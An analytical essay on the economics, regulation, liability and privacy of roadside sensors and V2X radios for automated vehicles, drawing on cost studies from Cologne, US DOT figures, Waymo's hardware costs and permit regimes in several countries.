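*Economic Analysis of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors for Connected and Automated Mobility* (Kloeker, Joeken and Eckstein, 2023) estimates the cost of putting sensors at every junction in several German cities. In Cologne, cameras and lidar at 8,610 sites would cost €1.36 billion over 15 years, or about €158,000 a site. Buying and installing the equipment accounts for 23% of the total. Most of the rest goes on maintenance and replacing components every four years or so. Motorway sites cost more, roughly €207,000 each, because they need their own masts and power supply.

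At the study's discount rate of 1.75%, this comes to about €16,000 a year for a motorway site and €12,000 for an urban one. The table uses invented traffic figures and an assumed density of three sites per kilometre. That is close to the density of radio units on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where US DOT (2025) counted 150 along 28 miles.

| | Busy motorway | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day | 80,000 | 500 |
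| Yearly cost per kilometre | €48,000 | €36,000 |
| Benefit needed per vehicle-kilometre if all vehicles are automated | 0.16 cents | 20 cents |
| Benefit needed if 5% are automated | 3.3 cents | €3.95 |

US DOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) cites a 2017 NHTSA estimate that two warning systems linking cars to one another could save $55 to $74 billion a year in crash costs once every car had them. Americans drive about 5.4 trillion km a year, so the saving is a little over one cent per kilometre. This probably overstates the crash savings for driverless cars, which have fewer crashes to prevent, though they might also save money on remote assistance.

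At one cent, and with euros and dollars treated as equal, the motorway breaks even with about 13,000 automated vehicles a day, or one vehicle in six. The quiet street needs nearly 10,000 a day, which is 20 times its total traffic. Warnings that also reach human drivers would lower the threshold on the motorway, but no plausible change in the assumptions would make the quiet street break even. Kloeker and colleagues treat putting sensors at every junction as an upper limit and don't recommend it.

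Transmitting signal data is far cheaper because it needs no sensors. US DOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025) puts a roadside radio unit at $3,000 to $5,000, plus $1,000 to $1,500 for a mobile data link and $4,000 to $5,000 if the signal needs a new controller. A fibre connection can add more than $20,000. Upkeep is $1,800 to $3,500 a year, according to US DOT's *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs* (2024). Equipping all 350,000 American signals at $10,000 each would cost about $3.5 billion, and maintaining the equipment would cost roughly $0.6 to $1.2 billion a year. Sensors at the same junctions would cost about €55 billion over 15 years at Cologne's prices.

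### Does road equipment make cars cheaper?

Waymo's latest hardware costs less than $20,000 a car, under half the price of the previous generation, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). Each Waymo car was driving about 85,000 km a year in spring 2026. If the hardware lasts five years at that rate, it costs less than 5 cents per kilometre. A private car that drives 15,000 km a year for 15 years would cover about half that distance, so the same $20,000 would come to about 9 cents per kilometre.

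On a busy motorway, roadside sensors would cost much less than this for each vehicle that passes. But a car can do without its own lidar only if every road it uses has sensors to replace it, including quiet streets where they would cost far too much per vehicle. In practice, the roadside equipment is therefore an extra cost on top of the car's own sensors. The €1.36 billion that Cologne would need could buy about 75,000 sets of Waymo's hardware, some 17 times as many as Waymo's current fleet uses.

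The authority also pays for equipment that mostly benefits taxi companies and their passengers. It could recover the money by charging automated vehicles per kilometre or by selling them data. *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China's Road Connectivity Plan* (Liu, Qin and Ding, 2024) reports that Beijing's demonstration zone already supplies signal and blind-spot data to Baidu and signal countdowns to Audi. However, companies will pay less for data as their cars improve.

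Because most of the cost is upkeep, a construction grant can leave a city with equipment it can't afford to run. Chace told the Senate that agencies' purchasing rules suit one-off construction, while digital systems need yearly licences and continuous maintenance. Liu and colleagues quote a chip company employee as saying that some Chinese projects had used cheap consumer-grade chips and switched the systems on only for official inspections. That is one anonymous account, but a city with money to build a system and none to operate it might well do the same.

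### Each side waits for the other

A V2X message is useful only if the road has a transmitter and the car has a receiver. If 20% of roads and 5% of cars are equipped, and traffic is spread evenly, 1% of the distance driven is by equipped cars on equipped roads. Carmakers and road authorities each gain little from installing their equipment until the other has installed much of theirs. Shailen Bhatt, then head of the Federal Highway Administration, called this a "chicken-or-egg argument" in Highways News' *US DoT issues V2X deployment roadmap*.

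In January 2017 NHTSA proposed to break the deadlock by requiring V2X radios in all new cars and light vans. Most organisations that commented supported this, while most individuals objected, often over privacy or hacking. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, saying in the Federal Register (2023) that the 2020 changes to the radio band and standard had made it out of date. Final rules for the new radios followed in November 2024, according to ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025).

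The 2024 federal plan had no mandate and no dedicated funding. It aimed to equip 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and 50% by 2031, as Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways* reports, and to cover the whole country by 2036. The grants that accompanied the plan had few vehicles to serve. Maricopa County in Arizona received $19.6 million to connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, to about 400 vehicles, or about $49,000 per vehicle (Blackman (2024)).

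Receivers haven't become cheap either. US DOT (2017) published an estimate of about $350 per car by 2020, but Tennessee's figure in 2025 was $2,000 to $3,000. Mass production would lower the cost, and each side is also waiting for that.

China is a better test of the deadlock than America, because the Chinese state chose the newer technology and paid for the roads first. The American government changed the radio standard halfway through, so a carmaker that had fitted the old radios would have wasted its money. Liu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Chinese governments could invest more than 600 billion yuan by the end of 2024. Yet only 2.21% of new passenger cars in 2024 had factory-fitted V2X, according to ResearchInChina's *Vehicle-road-cloud Integration and C-V2X Industry Research Report, 2025* (2025), which forecast a little over 8% by 2028. All About Industries' *Connected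 Driving is an Expensive Vision* explains that carmakers still couldn't see how the receivers would pay for themselves.

So equipping some roads first was not enough. Requiring receivers in every new car might work, but neither country has tried it. It is easier to use a network that people already have. Chace describes alerts about emergency vehicles and roadworks sent over mobile networks to navigation apps such as Waze and to built-in car displays. Closure notices can reach robotaxis the same way. A company that connects its computers to one state's feed can use it the same day for every car it runs there, even if no other company connects.

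### How fast can roads and cars change?

Road markings on busy roads wear out within a few years, so an authority can apply a better standard during normal repainting. Signal controllers typically last 15 to 20 years. If a city fitted radios only when it replaced controllers, and each controller lasted 20 years, 30% of its signals would have radios after six years. New lanes take longest. Michigan chose a developer for its connected corridor in 2020 and still has no lane reserved for automated vehicles.

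Waymo introduced its fifth generation of hardware in March 2020 and announced in February 2026 that the sixth was ready for passengers (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*). Roadside units are replaced about as often, every five to ten years according to US DOT's *Estimated annual DSRC site operations, maintenance and replacement costs*. But Waymo has only a few thousand vehicles to re-equip, while American road agencies have hundreds of thousands of signals. Waymo's fleet grew from about 2,500 cars in February 2026 to nearly 4,500 in November.

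Software changes much faster than road equipment. Waymo's first fix for closed freeway lanes took about two months, and although it failed, the company could try again within months. Templeton's argument about slow public works is strongest here, because an authority that installs the wrong equipment has to keep it for years or pay to replace it. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, 125 of the 150 radio units used the old standard, and converting them cost about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each.

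Paint and backup batteries for signals don't carry this risk, because they work with any car.

### Who decides where a car may drive itself?

The manufacturer writes the operating domain, but in most places it needs somebody's permission to use it.

| Place | Who approves the operating domain |
|---|---|
| United States, federal level | Nobody in advance; manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act on defects |
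| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), by permit; a separate commission licenses robotaxi services |
| Germany | A federal agency approves the vehicle, and a second authority, usually the state's, approves the operating area |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, who authorise a vehicle for stated locations and circumstances under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Japan | The transport ministry approves the vehicle's operating conditions, and a prefectural commission permits the service on its route or area |

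Before deploying cars under California's April 2026 rules, a manufacturer must certify that it has driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain", according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. At the injury-crash rate Shladover gave for human drivers, somebody driving 50,000 miles at 30 mph would have less than a 3% chance of an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance is very weak evidence of safety. The permit therefore has to depend mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists the safety case among the new requirements.

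The state can also restrict where driverless vehicles operate. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that heavy driverless lorries may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only to reach their operating domain. In November, the DMV removed freeways from the roads Waymo's driverless cars could use.

Germany's law, passed in 2021, suits buses and shuttles on known routes, because an official can examine the streets together with the vehicle. It is much less suited to cars that could drive anywhere, because the company would still need approval for each area, and its cars might be ready for a town years before anybody approved them there. Britain's Act is more flexible, since ministers could in principle authorise a car for every road in the country. But for driverless taxi services, it also provides for permits that need the consent of the local taxi-licensing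 authority.

An international regulation should remove some of this duplication. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules requiring automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human, with support from the European Union, Japan, Britain, China and the United States (UN News (2026)). UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, but under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months to object to a draft the UN received on 28 July, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but each will still decide which driverless services may use its roads.

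The American government has moved away from approving automated vehicles in advance. NHTSA withdrew a plan for a voluntary programme to review the vehicles and their operators.

These permits create a problem for vehicles that rely on roadside equipment. If a bus may turn right at a junction only while a lidar on a lamp post is working, the operator's permission to run the route depends on the city's maintenance budget. The regulator can make the operator stop when the lidar fails, but usually can't make the city repair it.

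### When the road is wrong

Suppose a roadside lidar wrongly reports that a junction is clear, an automated bus turns, and an oncoming car hits it. Software in Shijonawate produced this kind of false message, but people on board intervened. In Britain, the injured person would usually claim from the bus's insurer, which must pay for accidents that a self-driving vehicle causes and can then try to recover the money from anyone else at fault. This protects the victim fairly well, but it is less clear whether the insurer can recover anything from the city or the company that built the lidar.

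Responsibility is simpler to assign when a closure notice is missing. Crews sometimes close lanes without telling anyone, and a driverless car has to recognise cones just as a human driver does. The operator would find it hard to blame the authority unless the cones were missing too, or the authority had promised complete notices.

English law shows why an authority might prefer to publish nothing. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver who had crashed at the crest of a hill argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the council's duty to maintain the road didn't include warning drivers of an obvious danger. But an authority that creates a danger, for example by misleading drivers, can be liable. By that reasoning, a council is more likely to be liable for publishing a wrong message than for publishing nothing.

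The sums could be large compared with the cost of the equipment. Suppose automated vehicles make 5,000 turns a day at a junction, the sensor wrongly reports "clear" once in a million turns, and one false report in 20 leads to a crash costing €200,000. The expected crash cost is about €18,000 a year, while the equipment costs €12,000. These rates are invented, but they show that a sensor should be extremely reliable before it is allowed to authorise turns.

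Liu and colleagues report that many Chinese carmakers fear that using road data will increase their liability, because no rules establish who is responsible when a car that uses a smart road crashes. In the European Union, a new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats some digital services, such as the traffic data in a navigation system, as parts of the product. A carmaker that builds a city's data feed into its cars may therefore be liable for errors in that data.

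Authorities will probably publish data with a disclaimer, and manufacturers will treat it as advice. That is good enough for roadworks, but at a blind junction somebody has to accept responsibility for the "all clear" message. This is easiest to arrange on a bus route, where one contract can cover the vehicle, the sensor and the repairs. The contract should also require both sides to keep signed, time-stamped records of every message, so that an investigator can determine which of them failed.

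Legislators could also require authorities to supply road data. Britain's 2024 Act allows ministers to make traffic authorities provide their legal orders, such as speed limits and road closures, in digital form. That would make publishing the data routine, but it doesn't by itself settle who pays when an entry is wrong.

### Who gets filmed, and who gets left out?

Roadside cameras record everyone who passes, including people who never use an automated car. V2X radios broadcast a car's position and speed many times a minute, so anyone with enough receivers could track the car. The radios reduce this risk by regularly changing the certificates that identify them.

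Under the American plan, operators should collect as little personal information as possible, keep it for the shortest practical time, use it only for its intended purpose, and give people notice and options for consent. Pedestrians can't realistically consent to a camera on a lamp post, but a city can at least process the images on the spot, send out only positions and speeds, and delete the rest. It could also use radar, which doesn't record faces and works in the dark. In Cologne, radar alone would cost €660 million, about half as much as cameras with lidar, but Kloeker and colleagues rank it as the least accurate of the sensors they compared.

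Selling traffic data to insurers or advertisers would help pay for the equipment, but it would break the privacy promise to use the data only for its original purpose.

Equipping a junction is more likely to break even in busy places, which are often rich too. In China, it costs about 500,000 yuan per junction, or more than 1 million with maintenance and software. Beijing can afford that, but many indebted provincial governments can't. A similar gap could open within a city if officials equip the business district before the outer suburbs. People in unequipped districts might just wait longer at junctions if the cars merely benefit from the equipment, but they would get no service at all if the cars depend on it.

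Cologne's sensors would cost about €1,270 per resident over 15 years, and residents would help to pay for them even if they never rode in an automated vehicle. A charge on automated vehicles in the equipped districts would be fairer than a general tax, but it would have to be very high to cover the bill while there are few such vehicles.

Grants can help poorer places if they cover the whole cost. A $20 million federal programme for sharing highway data between states, announced in November 2026, will pay up to 100% of eligible costs and requires no local contribution, according to FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026). Shared data is easier to spread evenly than sensors, because a robotaxi company can read a closure notice from a poor district as easily as one from a rich one. Somebody in the poor district still has to enter the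 closure, though, and a council that keeps its roadworks records on paper will need to pay for staff before it needs lidar.
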